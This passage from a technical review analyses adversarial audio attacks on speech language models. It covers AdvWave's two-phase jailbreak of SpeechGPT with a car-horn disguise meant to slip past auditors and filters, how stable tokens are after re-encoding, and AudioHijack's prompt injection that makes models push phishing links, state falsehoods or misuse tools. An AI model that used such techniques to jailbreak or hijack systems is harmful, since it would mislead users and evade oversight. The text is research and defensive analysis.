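| 4.0 | 5 (wrong) | 8.00 | 16.00 | 16.00 |

With the nearest other centre, the margin keeps the loss positive at 0.4 even though the token is already correct. The boundary between the two clusters lies at 0.5, but the loss reaches zero only once the feature is at 0 or below, half a unit inside the target's region. In general, the feature must clear the boundary by $\alpha$ divided by twice the distance between the two centres, so the margin is wide for neighbouring clusters and narrow for distant ones. The margin leaves some room for small errors, such as rounding when the attacker saves the audio. Kang and colleagues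 don't report how far apart SpeechGPT's centres lie, so it's unclear whether 1.0 is a strict margin or a lax one.

The nearest-centre version also makes the stopping rule meaningful. Each frame with a wrong token adds at least 1.0 to the loss, and the classifier's term can only increase it, so a total below 0.1 guarantees that every frame has the right token. Under the printed formula, a total below 0.1 guarantees nothing about the tokens. Even with the nearest-centre version, a run that stops at 3,000 epochs has no such guarantee, and Kang and colleagues don't say how often that happened.

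### Why a triplet loss beats squared error

Kang and colleagues also tried a mean-squared-error loss, which only pulls each feature towards its target's centre. They found the triplet loss "facilitates the optimization much better", though they give no numbers.

The likely reason is that distance to the target doesn't reliably predict which token a frame gets. With the same three centres and 1 as the target, a feature at 2.5 gets the right token with a squared error of 2.25, while a feature at 0.4 gets the wrong token with a squared error of 0.36. Minimizing squared error therefore pushes harder on the frame that is already correct. The nearest-centre triplet loss is 0 for the correct frame and 1.20 for the wrong one.

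This matters more in a real recording, where pulling a correct frame closer to its centre can disturb a neighbouring frame that is close to a boundary. The triplet loss stops pulling on a frame once that frame clears the margin.

### Is the formula a misprint?

The inner maximum is probably a misprint. The sentence after the formula says that each feature should be close to its target's centre "and away from others", which fits the nearest competitor much better than the farthest. The error is also easy to make. One can define the loss by comparing the target with every other cluster and keeping the worst case, which means taking the maximum over $i$ of

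$$\lVert x_j - c_{I_j} \rVert^2 - \lVert x_j - c_i \rVert^2.$$

That maximum selects the nearest other centre because the distance has a minus sign. Moving the maximum past the minus sign without changing it to a minimum gives the printed formula.

The reported results also point this way. SpeechGPT has 1,000 clusters, and the printed loss is above zero for a frame only if its target is the farthest centre or within the margin of being the farthest. If the target tokens were random and the margin small, this would be true of about one frame in a thousand, so a suffix of 100 frames would start with a retention loss of zero roughly nine times out of ten. It is hard to see how such a loss could beat squared error, which pulls every feature towards the right place.

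The same paper contains another slip of this kind. For models without audio tokens, Kang and colleagues direct the reader to the Phase II objective, but that objective includes the retention loss, which needs target tokens. They must mean their earlier formula, which uses the loss on the model's answer.

However, the maximum stayed in the formula through a revision that renamed this loss. AdvWave appears to have no public code, and the ICLR listing doesn't mention any, so the formula can't be checked against the implementation. If the code did follow the printed formula, Phase II had hardly any control over the tokens, and some other part of the procedure would have to explain the success rate. Anyone who reimplements the attack to test a defence should use the nearest other centre, since following the printed formula could make the defence look much stronger than it is.

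### Matching the target to the model

A suitable target response depends on both the model and the form of the request, since a model begins a tutorial differently from an email or a script. Kang and colleagues therefore construct a separate target for each request and model.

First, GPT-4o rewrites the harmful request as a harmless one with the same structure, such as a request for a cake recipe. A text-to-speech system reads the new request aloud, and the attacked model answers it. GPT-4o then looks at how several such answers begin and writes an opening in the same style for the original request. The attacked model never has to answer the harmful request during this process, so its refusals don't interfere.

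Kang and colleagues print three of the targets they found for SpeechGPT. Two restate the task and introduce a list of steps or strategies, and the third is a general offer of help that doesn't mention the task. None includes the transcript that SpeechGPT writes before its reply, even though the paper cites this behavior as an example of why targets must differ between models. Presumably the loss applies to the reply after the transcript. If so, its value depends on the transcript the attacker supplies, and SpeechGPT may write a different one when given the finished audio with its adversarial suffix.

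Kang and colleagues compared their tailored targets with a fixed one, "Sure!", on all three models. The tailored targets had higher success rates on every model, although the results appear only as bar charts without exact values. This supports using a better target than "Sure!", but most of the tailored targets also name the task, which commits the model to a topic. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of matching the model's phrasing. A fairer comparison would use a fixed template that restates each request, so that only the match with the model's phrasing varied.

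### The suffix and the car horn

In Phase II, the attacker leaves the original recording unchanged and appends a short stretch of sound. Kang and colleagues chose this over adding noise to the whole clip because even small perturbations can alter syllables and change what a listener hears.

The model may not receive the request intact, because the suffix can change the units of the request before it, as in the greedy attack. The retention loss covers every frame, so it reflects these changes. But an attacker who can adjust only the suffix can repair them only indirectly.

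Without further constraints, the optimized audio "often sounds screechy", as Kang and colleagues put it. They worry that human auditors or noise filters would notice. This gives an attacker some reason to care about sound quality even when the attacker is also the user, because the company running the model may review what it receives. Their remedy is to add a second term to the objective in Phase II:

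$$\min_a \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(a) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}}(a, q).$$

Here $q$ is the label of an everyday sound, by default a car horn, and $\lambda$ is the term's weight. To compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}}$ when attacking SpeechGPT, the attacker gives the audio to a second speech model, Qwen2-Audio, and asks whether it is simply that sound. The loss is the cross-entropy between Qwen2-Audio's answer and the desired label. Qwen2-Audio takes continuous features, so gradients can flow from its answer back to the waveform.

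The two terms can conflict because the tokens from Phase I may require speech-like features in an order that no car horn would produce, while the classifier pushes the audio away from speech. How well one waveform can satisfy both terms depends on how much of the sound HuBERT ignores. Kang and colleagues don't give their value of $\lambda$, which controls this trade-off.

AdvWave tested the classifier term only on Qwen2-Audio. With a car horn, a dog bark or an air conditioner as the desired sound, the term raised the stealthiness score and left the success rate about the same. Qwen2-Audio has no target tokens, so the experiment gives little idea of how much the disguise would weaken the attack on SpeechGPT. The experiment is also somewhat circular, because Qwen2-Audio was both the target of the attack and the classifier.

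The attacker optimizes the suffix so that a classifier labels it "car horn", but adversarial research has found many inputs that a neural network labels as an object they don't resemble. People would have to listen to the suffix to judge whether it sounds like a car horn.

### Results on SpeechGPT

Kang and colleagues tested AdvWave on 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, which they converted to speech. They measured success in two ways. The first counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of common refusals. The second uses a language model fine-tuned for the purpose to decide whether the answer is harmful and addresses the request. Both use SpeechGPT's text output because audio models were imprecise at evaluating its speech.

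| Attack on SpeechGPT | Success by refusal phrases | Success by judge model | Stealthiness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 0.065 | 0.053 | 1.000 |
| GCG, read aloud | 0.179 | 0.170 | 0.453 |
| BEAST, read aloud | 0.075 | 0.060 | 0.485 |
| AutoDAN, read aloud | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.289 |
| AdvWave | 0.643 | 0.603 | 0.723 |

AdvWave succeeded about three and a half times as often as GCG, the best of the other attacks. With 520 requests, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.56 to 0.64 for AdvWave's judge score and 0.14 to 0.20 for GCG's, so chance can't account for the gap. The two measures of success also give nearly the same results here.

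A success rate of 0.643 is impossible if each of the 520 requests got one yes-or-no verdict, because 334 successes would give 0.642 and 335 would give 0.644. Kang and colleagues may have averaged several runs or left out some requests. Neither would change the conclusion, but anyone replicating the work would need to know which they did.

The result is less impressive because the baselines were weak. Kang and colleagues ran GCG, BEAST and AutoDAN, which are attacks on text models, on Llama 2 and converted the resulting prompts to audio with a text-to-speech system. GCG's suffixes are strings of odd characters whose effect depends on the exact text tokens, and much of that is lost when they are read aloud. Llama 2 is also an imperfect stand-in for SpeechGPT, which Zhang and colleagues built on the original LLaMA. On SpeechGPT, AutoDAN did worse than asking directly, although it reached 0.723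 on Qwen2-Audio according to the judge. AutoDAN's prompts are long, and SpeechGPT may have trouble following long recordings.

AdvWave, by contrast, optimized its suffix on SpeechGPT itself. The comparison shows that access to the attacked model's weights helps a great deal, but it can't isolate the contribution of the two-phase method because no other attack in the table had the same access. Kang and colleagues test the tailored targets and the classifier separately, but not the two phases. Useful comparisons would include a random suffix, a single-stage attack with an estimated gradient, and the Phase I tokens fed directly to the language model. They also don't report how often the recovered audio yields the intended tokens.

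SpeechGPT was the hardest of the three models to attack, which the AdvWave paper attributes to "extensive instruction tuning" on user conversations. This seems doubtful, because SpeechGPT's spoken instruction data was small and its training had no stage devoted to refusals. It also complied with plain requests slightly more often than Qwen2-Audio did (5.3 percent against 1.5 percent), yet AdvWave succeeded on 88.4 percent of requests to Qwen2-Audio. A simpler explanation is that only SpeechGPT has a discrete step, which adds a stage at which the attack can fail, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

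### What the stealthiness score measures

AdvWave's score of 0.723 is the average of three components, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$S_{\text{stealth}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(S_{\text{NSR}} + S_{\text{Mel-Sim}} + S_{\text{Human}}\right).$$

The first score is based on the noise-to-signal ratio between the added sound and the original: $S_{\text{NSR}} = 1 - \text{NSR}/20$, where 20 is an upper limit that Kang and colleagues chose from experience. The second takes the cosine similarity between the mel-spectrograms of the original and the attack audio, which show how much energy each recording has at each pitch over time. It rescales the result from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, so two unrelated recordings with a cosine of 0 would still get 0.5. For the third, two annotators heard the original clip and then the modified one, and rated how likely it was that the only change was added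 natural background noise.

Kang and colleagues publish only the average of the three components of AdvWave's score, which barely constrains the human rating. The components must add up to 2.17, so the human rating could be as low as 0.17 if the other two were perfect, or as high as 1.0 if they were mediocre. Yet they claim in the abstract that human evaluations confirm the audio to be "indistinguishable from natural sounds". The published average is not enough to support that claim, though the annotators' scores may well do so.

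The score also favours AdvWave over the text attacks because it measures similarity to the original recording. AdvWave keeps that recording and adds to the end of it. A text attack changes the words, so a new synthetic recording replaces the original and will score low on any measure of similarity to it, even if the new recording sounds like natural speech. AutoDAN, which writes the most fluent prompts of the three, has the lowest score. A listener who had never heard the original might rank the attacks differently.

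The ICLR version also says that high stealthiness makes AdvWave "less detectable by real-world guardrail systems". Kang and colleagues didn't run the audio through any such system. A filter that looks at token sequences or checks for unusual endings might catch a convincing car horn as easily as a screech.

### Other results under the AdvWave name

The paper's headline judge score of 0.746 is an average over SpeechGPT, Qwen2-Audio and Llama-Omni. Only the SpeechGPT score measures the two-stage attack, because the other two models take continuous features. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the input to both as a log-mel spectrogram, which the model encodes without assigning it to clusters. Kang and colleagues still credit "dual-phase optimization" for a Qwen2-Audio example, though it isn't clear what the first phase would have searched for.

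The Llama-Omni figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because that model already complied with more than half of the plain requests according to the judge model, and with far more according to the refusal-phrase score.

AdvWave's result on GPT-4o's speech interface, which appears only in the preprint, came from rewritten prompts rather than optimized audio. The judge counted the rewritten prompts as successful on 99.4 percent of 330 requests in 11 categories, compared with 8.2 percent for plain requests.

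The preprint reports one test of optimized audio on GPT-4o. Kang and colleagues submitted audio that they had optimized against SpeechGPT, and it had a low success rate. We would expect this if the suffix works by producing particular SpeechGPT units, which mean nothing to a model that encodes sound differently. The result also suggests that attackers can't yet break a closed model by running a two-stage attack on an open one and reusing the audio, though one pair of models is a small sample.

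Later work uses the name AdvWave for several of these methods. *JALMBench* (2025), a benchmark of jailbreaks for audio models, summarises the two phases but describes running the black-box version, in which GPT-4o both rewrites the prompts and judges the answers. Its AdvWave figures therefore measure how well prompt rewriting works. Chen, Kim and colleagues tested AdvWave-P, a variant that adds faint noise to the whole recording, on Qwen2-Audio. It succeeded on 76.7 percent of the 520 AdvBench requests, against 0.8 percent for clean audio. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the automatic judge had missed some successes, and the corrected estimate is about 87 percent. That is close to the 88.4 percent that Kang and colleagues reported for Qwen2-Audio, which makes their figure for continuous models more credible but does not test the 60 percent for SpeechGPT.

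## What is lost when tokens become sound and are tokenized again

A two-stage attack needs audio that the tokenizer turns back into the tokens the search found, or into something close to them. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues report how many of their tokens were unchanged after the audio was tokenized again.

Better figures come from research on watermarks for synthetic speech. A token watermark is a slight bias in the tokens that a speech model picks, which a detector with a secret key can recognise later. The detector receives only audio and must tokenize it again, so every token that changes in the process weakens the signal. Wu, Milis and colleagues (2025) call this change in tokens "retokenization mismatch" in *Robust Distortion-Free Watermark for Autoregressive Audio Generation Models*. Attackers face the same mismatch, although watermark researchers measure it on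 ordinary speech.

### Why the decoder doesn't undo the tokenizer

Let $D$ stand for whichever network turns tokens into audio, whether a vocoder or a codec decoder. Developers train it so that $D(T(a))$, the sound rebuilt from a recording's tokens, resembles the recording $a$. An attacker needs something else, namely

$$T(D(I)) = I,$$

and ordinary training never checks this. *LILAC* (2026), which presents a new speech codec, notes that developers train codecs to reconstruct sound after a single pass, and that almost all existing codecs drift when the audio goes round again.

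If the cluster centres are at 0 and 1, a frame with a feature value of 0.45 gets the token for the centre at 0. The decoder receives that token and its neighbours, but not the value 0.45, and produces a plausible sound. If the new sound has a feature value of 0.55, a listener may hear no difference, but the tokenizer now assigns it the token for the centre at 1.

Tokens are more likely to change because codec encoders and HuBERT both use neighbouring frames to compute each frame's feature. Even if the decoder reproduces one frame perfectly, small errors in the frames around it can push its feature across the boundary between two tokens.

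In *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of context separately. They encoded a whole recording, then cut out a 0.2-second slice and encoded it alone. The sound in the slice is identical both times, so any difference in its tokens comes from the missing context. The table gives the share of tokens that stayed the same.

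| Codec | Bitrate (kbps) | Codebooks | All codebooks | First three codebooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 4.5 | 6 | 47% | 61% |
| EnCodec | 8.25 | 11 | 33% | 61% |
| HiFiCodec | 3.0 | 4 | 41% | 47% |
| DAC | 4.0 | 8 | 39% | 48% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 4.0 | 8 | 15% | 27% |
| FunCodec | 4.0 | 8 | 7% | 16% |
| Codec trained for consistency | 4.0 | 8 | 71% | 89% |

Liu and colleagues trained the codec in the last row to produce similar features with and without context, and before and after slight changes to the sound's phase. It keeps ten times as many tokens as FunCodec, although the two score almost the same for reconstructed sound quality at 4 kbps (3.25 and 3.26 on PESQ, a standard measure). A codec can therefore sound good whether or not its tokens are stable.

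Bitrate is also a poor predictor of how many tokens stay the same. At 4 kbps, the share ranges from 7 to 71 percent. EnCodec's average falls at higher bitrates because they add later codebooks, which are less stable, but its first three codebooks are equally consistent at every bitrate. The published averages imply that about 61 percent of EnCodec's tokens stay the same in codebooks 1 to 3, 33 percent in 4 to 6, 20 percent in 7 and 8, and 12 percent in 9 to 11.

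A slice this short is a severe test because few of its frames are far from an edge, though slices of 0.3 and 0.4 seconds gave a similar pattern. These figures don't measure the effect of decoding and re-encoding, since the comparison doesn't use the decoder. They show that the same sound doesn't always get the same token, so an attacker who collected one short clip for every token and spliced the clips together in the right order would get many of the tokens wrong.

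### Merged repeats and the frame grid

SpeechGPT's tokenizer merges adjacent repeats, so the number of tokens can change as well as their identity. The vocoder must first set how many frames each unit lasts. Suppose it receives the units A, B, A and makes each two or three frames long. The table shows what can happen when the tokenizer gets one or two frames wrong.

| Frames after re-tokenization | Units after merging | Result |
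|---|---|---|
| A A A B B A A | A B A | Correct |
| A A B B B A A | A B A | Correct, although one frame is wrong |
| A C A B B A A | A C A B A | Two extra units |
| A A A A A A A | A | Two units lost |

Merging hides an error at the border between two units, where the wrong frame joins the neighbouring unit. An error in the middle of a long unit splits it and adds two units to the sequence. Units that last only one frame are the most fragile, because a single wrong frame can remove them.

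Insertions and deletions also make mismatch harder to measure. One extra unit near the start shifts every later unit by one place, so a position-by-position comparison counts almost all of them as wrong. Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, avoids this problem. *MARC* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026), which presents a watermarking method, counts changed tokens by comparing those at the same index, and acknowledges that its counts include timing errors as well as true substitutions. It uses the counts to group tokens and reports only how well watermarks survive, so its results can't be converted into a mismatch rate.

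A shift in timing can change the tokens even without any merging, because a tokenizer cuts audio into frames from a fixed starting point. Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026), in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, tested this on Moshi with KGW, an existing watermark that favours a fixed quarter of the vocabulary. The detector recognised 78 percent of Moshi's unaltered answers. Mimi's frames last 80 milliseconds. Delaying the audio by 20 milliseconds reduced detection to 8 percent, and delaying it by 40 milliseconds reduced it to 4 percent. A delay of 80 milliseconds, exactly one frame, left it at 78 percent.

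HuBERT-style units have the same weakness. Xu and colleagues shifted audio from SpiritLM, which uses such units, by half of a 20-millisecond frame. For a typical clip, the chance of finding equally strong evidence of a KGW watermark in unmarked audio rose from about 1 in 3,500 to 1 in 12.

An attacker who submits an audio file controls where the first frame starts, but one who plays the audio through a loudspeaker to a model that is already listening does not. In the second case, a delay too short to notice could change many tokens.

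### Why later codebooks are less stable

In a residual codec, each codebook encodes what the previous ones left over. For example, a one-dimensional codec might have a first codebook with entries at 0 and 1, and a second with entries at −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. A feature at 0.48 gets the entry 0, leaving a remainder of 0.48, which the second codebook rounds to 0.4. A feature at 0.52 gets the entry 1, leaving −0.48, which the second codebook rounds to −0.4. The two features have no tokens in common, although the decoder would rebuild them as 0.4 and 0.6, which are fairly close.

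Later codebooks also make finer distinctions. Moving the feature from 0.15 to 0.25 changes the second token but not the first. A decoder can therefore be accurate enough to preserve the early tokens but not the later ones.

Lee, Jeong and Liu measured both effects together in Mimi, which has 2,048 entries in each codebook and runs at about 1.1 kbps. They encoded 20 hours of audiobook recordings, decoded the tokens to audio, encoded that audio again and compared the two sets of tokens, counting only those that occurred at least 50 times.

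| Codebook level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens unchanged | 72% | 39% | 26% | 25% | 20% | 21% | 19% | 17% |

On average, only about 30 percent of the tokens were the same after the audio was tokenized again. At most about 17 percent of frames kept all eight tokens, because the last level's token stayed the same no more often than that.

The fall from 72 to 39 percent probably occurs because the first codebook encodes phonetic content, which makes it more stable. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that, in other codecs, early codebooks hold content that depends little on context, while later ones hold fragile acoustic detail. Errors passing from the first codebook to the second are an unlikely cause, because Mimi's split quantizer keeps the first one out of the residual chain.

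### What ordinary speech tells us about attacks

For SpeechGPT, the most relevant measurement comes from SpiritLM, because both models use clustered HuBERT features and a vocoder. Wu and colleagues had SpiritLM answer six sets of prompts, turned its units into audio and tokenized the audio again. Between 36 and 43 percent of the units changed, depending on the prompt set.

An attacker who needs most of the units to stay intact therefore can't rely on the vocoder alone. This helps explain why Ma and colleagues and Kang and colleagues both adjust the waveform after synthesizing it. The measured rates are for audio before any such adjustment, so we can't use them to predict how many errors remain afterward.

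The Mimi experiment started from recordings, so real audio had produced every token sequence in it. Yet 28 percent of the first-level tokens changed when Mimi decoded the sequences into audio and tokenized that audio again. Mismatch can therefore be high even when a waveform that produces the right tokens exists.

None of these studies tested token sequences that an attacker had found by search. I expect a decoder to do worse on them, though how much worse is unknown. The decoder learned from tokens of real speech, while the search picks tokens for their effect on the language model.

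When re-encoding changes a token, the new one is often similar to the original. Wu and colleagues sorted SpiritLM's units into clusters by similarity, and about four in ten of the changed units stayed in the same cluster. With the 20 clusters they normally use, chance would give about one in twenty. Lee, Jeong and Liu found that when a Mimi token changes, it usually becomes one of a few that sound similar, and *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) builds a watermark from groups of tokens that re-encoding tends to confuse. Whether this helps an attacker depends on whether similar-sounding tokens also have similar effects on the model's answer.

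### Token sequences that no audio produces

Some sequences are out of reach for any decoder. Define the reachable set as the token sequences that some waveform produces:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, I : T(a) = I \ \text{for some waveform } a \,\}.$$

Some token sequences are unreachable from any audio because of how the tokenizer works. For example, merging adjacent repeats rules out any sequence with the same unit twice in a row. The cause is not a lack of waveforms, since four seconds of 16-bit audio at 16,000 samples per second can take about $10^{308{,}000}$ forms, while there are only $10^{600}$ sequences of 200 SpeechGPT units.

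A residual codec may be unable to produce some combinations of tokens within a single frame. In the one-dimensional codec above, no feature can get the entry 0 from the first codebook and 0.8 from the second. The entry 0.8 requires a remainder above 0.6, but a feature above 0.6 would have got the entry 1 from the first codebook. A search that treats the two tokens as independent choices will still include this combination.

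The token search can end outside the reachable set because it feeds tokens straight to the language model without using the tokenizer. If reachability were unrelated to the loss, the best sequence found would be reachable as often as any other sequence the search might visit. It may be reachable less often because SpeechGPT was trained on units from real recordings. That training did little to shape its behaviour on sequences that no recording produces, and some of them may have unusually low losses.

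A successful audio recovery proves that some waveform produces the token sequence when tokenized. When recovery fails, it's hard to tell whether no such waveform exists or the optimizer didn't find it.

Recovery can fail because no waveform produces the token sequence or because the optimizer doesn't find one that does. To help tell these apart, researchers could tokenize real recordings and try to recover a waveform from the tokens alone. A waveform exists for each of these sequences, so any failure would come from the optimizer. If recovery worked much better on them than on searched sequences of the same length, it would be more likely that some searched sequences are unreachable, although they might also just be harder to recover.

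A third possibility is that a waveform produces the token sequence but sounds too unnatural for the attacker's purpose. A limit on noise can similarly rule out waveforms that would work, because it confines the attacker to those near the vocoder's output. In the greedy attack, mismatch fell at larger noise budgets. This must have come from relaxing the limit, because more noise can't help when no waveform produces the sequence.

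In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) used optimized noise to change nearly all the tokens of one speech tokenizer. But they only had to push the features away from their original values. An attacker recovering a token sequence must meet the much stricter requirement of bringing every feature into one particular region.

### How many errors an attack can survive

Suppose an attack needs all of its 200 tokens, and the tokenizer recovers each one correctly from the audio with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of an exact match is then $p^{200}$, which is about 13 percent when $p$ is 0.99 and about 0.004 percent when $p$ is 0.95. A 50 percent chance would require a $p$ of about 0.9965.

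The requirement is much easier to meet if the attack can tolerate a few errors. The last column of the table is for an attack that still works with up to five errors, a limit chosen only for illustration.

| Accuracy per token | Expected errors in 200 tokens | Exact match | At most five errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% | 98% |
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% | 6% |
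| 62% (about SpiritLM's average) | 76 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

Treating token errors as independent is a simplification, because one bad frame can disturb its neighbours, so errors tend to come in runs. If they always came in blocks of ten, a 200-token sequence would have 20 blocks, and at 95 percent accuracy all of them would be correct 36 percent of the time, compared with 0.004 percent if errors were independent. Tokens also differ in how easily they survive, which makes an exact match less likely. If half the tokens always returned and the other half had 90 percent accuracy, the average would still be 95 percent, but an exact match would be slightly less likely than if all tokens had equal accuracy. After an attacker has adjusted the audio, the remaining errors are the ones the adjustment did not fix, so they are unlikely to be spread evenly.

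The greedy attack showed that SpeechGPT tolerates some mismatch. Mismatch probably does the least harm in the spoken request, because a useful speech model has to understand speakers who produce different units for the same word.

The consequences of re-encoding are harder to judge for the appended units. The search chose them for their effect on the loss, and a substitute that sounds nearly the same may not have that effect. One wrong unit might be enough to make the suffix fail, or the suffix might work like a watermark, which adds up weak evidence from many tokens. KGW's detector still recognised 78 percent of Moshi's answers when it used only the first four codebooks, three of which lose most of their tokens in re-encoding.

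One could test how much re-encoding errors weaken an attack by replacing some units in a successful sequence with the substitutes that re-encoding typically introduces, then feeding the result directly to the language model. Repeating this with more substitutions each time would show how quickly the success rate falls.

### What this would mean for a model like Moshi

Both two-stage attacks target SpeechGPT, which has no residual codebooks, so their success rates provide little evidence about models that use codec tokens.

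Audio recovery looks considerably harder for Moshi. A four-second suffix covers 50 of Mimi's frames and contains 400 tokens. If the suffix behaved like ordinary speech, about 120 of those tokens would survive being decoded to audio and tokenized again. Correcting the rest would be difficult, because fixing an earlier token in the residual chain could undo the fix to a later one.

Mimi's tokens are also sensitive to loudness. When Lee, Jeong and Liu halved the amplitude of Moshi's speech, KGW's detection rate fell from 78 to 48 percent. An attack that reproduced its target tokens exactly at one volume might not do so at another.

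But an attacker might not need all 400 tokens. A search could vary only the 50 from the first codebook, which is the most stable, and accept whatever the other codebooks produce. Whether this would be enough depends on how strongly the acoustic codebooks affect Moshi's answers, which the re-encoding measurements can't show.

### Codecs that return the same tokens

Codec developers have their own reasons to reduce mismatch. In *Code Drift*, O'Reilly, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) found that some codecs noticeably degrade audio after as few as three rounds of encoding, which is a problem for anyone who repeatedly edits and saves a file. They fine-tuned a codec to make it more stable, without harming a model that generated audio from its tokens. *LILAC* proves that its codec is idempotent, meaning that a second round of decoding and encoding changes nothing.

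If a speech language model used an idempotent codec, audio recovery would become much easier. For any recording $a$, such a codec satisfies

$$T(D(T(a))) = T(a).$$

Every reachable sequence equals $T(a)$ for some audio $a$, so with a perfectly stable codec, decoding the sequence would produce audio that tokenizes back to it exactly. The attacker could also test whether a sequence is reachable by decoding it once and checking that the same tokens come back. With today's codecs, a sequence that fails this test may still be reachable, because the decoded audio often doesn't reproduce sequences that other audio would. This drift therefore gives models with codec tokens some accidental protection against two-stage attacks, which a more stable codec would remove.

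## Attacks that optimize the audio in a single stage

A single-stage attack adjusts the waveform directly to lower the loss on the target response. The attacker never chooses tokens, so the audio does not have to reproduce a particular token sequence. If the model has a quantizer, the attacker needs a substitute gradient for that step, because the true gradient does not pass through it.

Two attacks from 2026 optimize the audio in a single stage. AudioHijack estimates the missing gradient. CodecAttack changes a recording inside a separate codec and passes the decoded sound to the model. Only AudioHijack has results on discrete-token models, and they vary widely between models.

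### Estimating the gradient at the quantizer

Codec developers often train through a quantizer with the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if the quantizer's output equaled its input. This is reasonable inside a codec, where the chosen codebook entry has as many dimensions as the feature and usually lies close to it. A speech language model instead uses the token to look up an embedding in its own table. Chen and colleagues, who designed AudioHijack, point out that this embedding and the audio feature have different numbers of dimensions, so the estimator can't copy the gradient from one to the other. Even if the dimensions matched, the copied gradient would mean little because the coordinates of the two spaces don't correspond.

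AudioHijack replaces the choice of one token with a weighted mixture of all of them, using an established method called Gumbel-Softmax. For a frame with feature $x$ and cluster centres $c_1, \dots, c_K$, the weight of token $k$ is

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\big((-\lVert x - c_k \rVert + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp\big((-\lVert x - c_i \rVert + g_i)/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $g_k$ is random noise and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how evenly the weight is spread. If $E_k$ is the language model's embedding for token $k$, the mixture is $\sum_k w_k E_k$. It changes smoothly with $x$, so gradients can pass through it. The formula in the AudioHijack paper takes the logarithm of the negative distance, which is undefined. The version here uses the negative distance itself, as the released code probably does.

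Suppose the only two centres are at 0 and 1, and the feature is at 0.30. With a temperature of 1 and no noise, the nearer centre gets a weight of 0.599. Moving the feature to 0.31 lowers that weight to 0.594. The tokenizer assigns the same token in both cases, but the weight changes as the feature moves towards the other centre. The language model's gradient then indicates whether more of the other token's embedding would lower the loss.

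A very low temperature puts nearly all the weight on one centre, so the gradient almost vanishes again, while a very high one blends many embeddings almost equally and gives the attacker little information about any single token.

A real tokenizer always picks one token, so no recording can make the model receive a mixture. AudioHijack therefore feeds the model a single token at each step and uses the mixture only to compute the gradient. Chen and colleagues say that this simulates real inference, but in the standard method the noise also affects which token is picked. In the example above, the nearer centre would be picked only about 60 percent of the time, whereas the real tokenizer would always pick it. How often the noise changes the choice depends on how large the distances between features and centres are compared with the noise. The randomness may also help the attacker, because it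 favours features that lie well inside their regions, much as the margin in AdvWave's retention loss does.

### What AudioHijack was built to do

AudioHijack is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a user gives to a model. For example, the user might ask for a summary of a recording without knowing that the attacker has altered it. The attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know what the user will ask, and must keep the changes hard to notice.

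Chen and colleagues tested 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to hear nothing, refusing ordinary requests, stating falsehoods, passing on phishing links, adopting a persona and misusing tools. For each target response, they altered a 15-second clip to produce that response with 100 different user instructions, then tested it with 100 new ones. They also added a term to the loss to make the model attend more to the altered audio than to the user's instruction.

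The main result is an average success rate of 79 to 96 percent with instructions that the attack had not used in training. The lowest and highest averages both come from the tests of tool misuse, which covered three models, all with continuous features. For the other five kinds of misbehaviour, the averages over all 13 models ranged from 84 to 94 percent.

These rates can't be compared with the jailbreak rates for SpeechGPT in the two-stage attacks. AudioHijack's task is easier than a jailbreak in that most of its targets are sentences a safety-trained model is unlikely to refuse, such as a statement that the audio is empty. But the attacker also has to work around an unknown instruction and keep the sound close to the original. A user who jailbreaks their own model can ignore both constraints.

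### Results on the discrete-token models

Three of the 13 models take only discrete tokens: SpeechGPT, GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio. On SpeechGPT, the target text appeared in 23 to 57 percent of answers, depending on the misbehaviour, and the intended behaviour in 15 to 42 percent. The other models averaged above 91 percent for the target text and above 90 percent for the behaviour. Chen and colleagues give the individual scores for GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio only in a chart, but describe the attack as consistently effective on every type of model except SpeechGPT. VITA-Audio was one of the two models more likely to correct the false statements.

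So a quantizer alone doesn't force an attacker to search for tokens first and synthesize the audio second. The attack almost certainly learned something about the quantizer, because it succeeded so often on GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, where every useful gradient has to pass through it. Kimi-Audio is weaker evidence because gradients can also reach its waveform through the Whisper features.

The results are less precise than the number of trials suggests. The 1,000 trials on each model used only ten altered clips, one for each target response, and paired each clip with 100 instructions. A low score on SpeechGPT could be partly due to a few clips on which the optimization went badly.

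Chen and colleagues attribute SpeechGPT's low score to its vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens, which they say constrains the search space. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio have more than 16,300 each. But the number of possible sequences also depends on how many tokens a clip contains. GLM-4-Voice's tokenizer, which Kimi-Audio shares, produces 12.5 tokens per second, so a 15-second clip contains about 188 tokens of 14 bits each, or about 2,600 bits. SpeechGPT's tokenizer produces up to 750 tokens of ten bits each for the same clip. Even if merging repeats removed half of them, about 3,700 bits would remain, so SpeechGPT's search space is probably larger than GLM-4-Voice's.

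Chen and colleagues also suggest that a larger vocabulary allows finer changes, which is a more plausible explanation. With fewer centres, each region tends to be larger, so the sound has to change more before the token does. Ma and colleagues' experiment on SpeechGPT fits this explanation, since token mismatch stayed high until they allowed a fairly large noise budget. They did not need to hide the noise, whereas AudioHijack penalizes any change to the original sound except some added reverberation.

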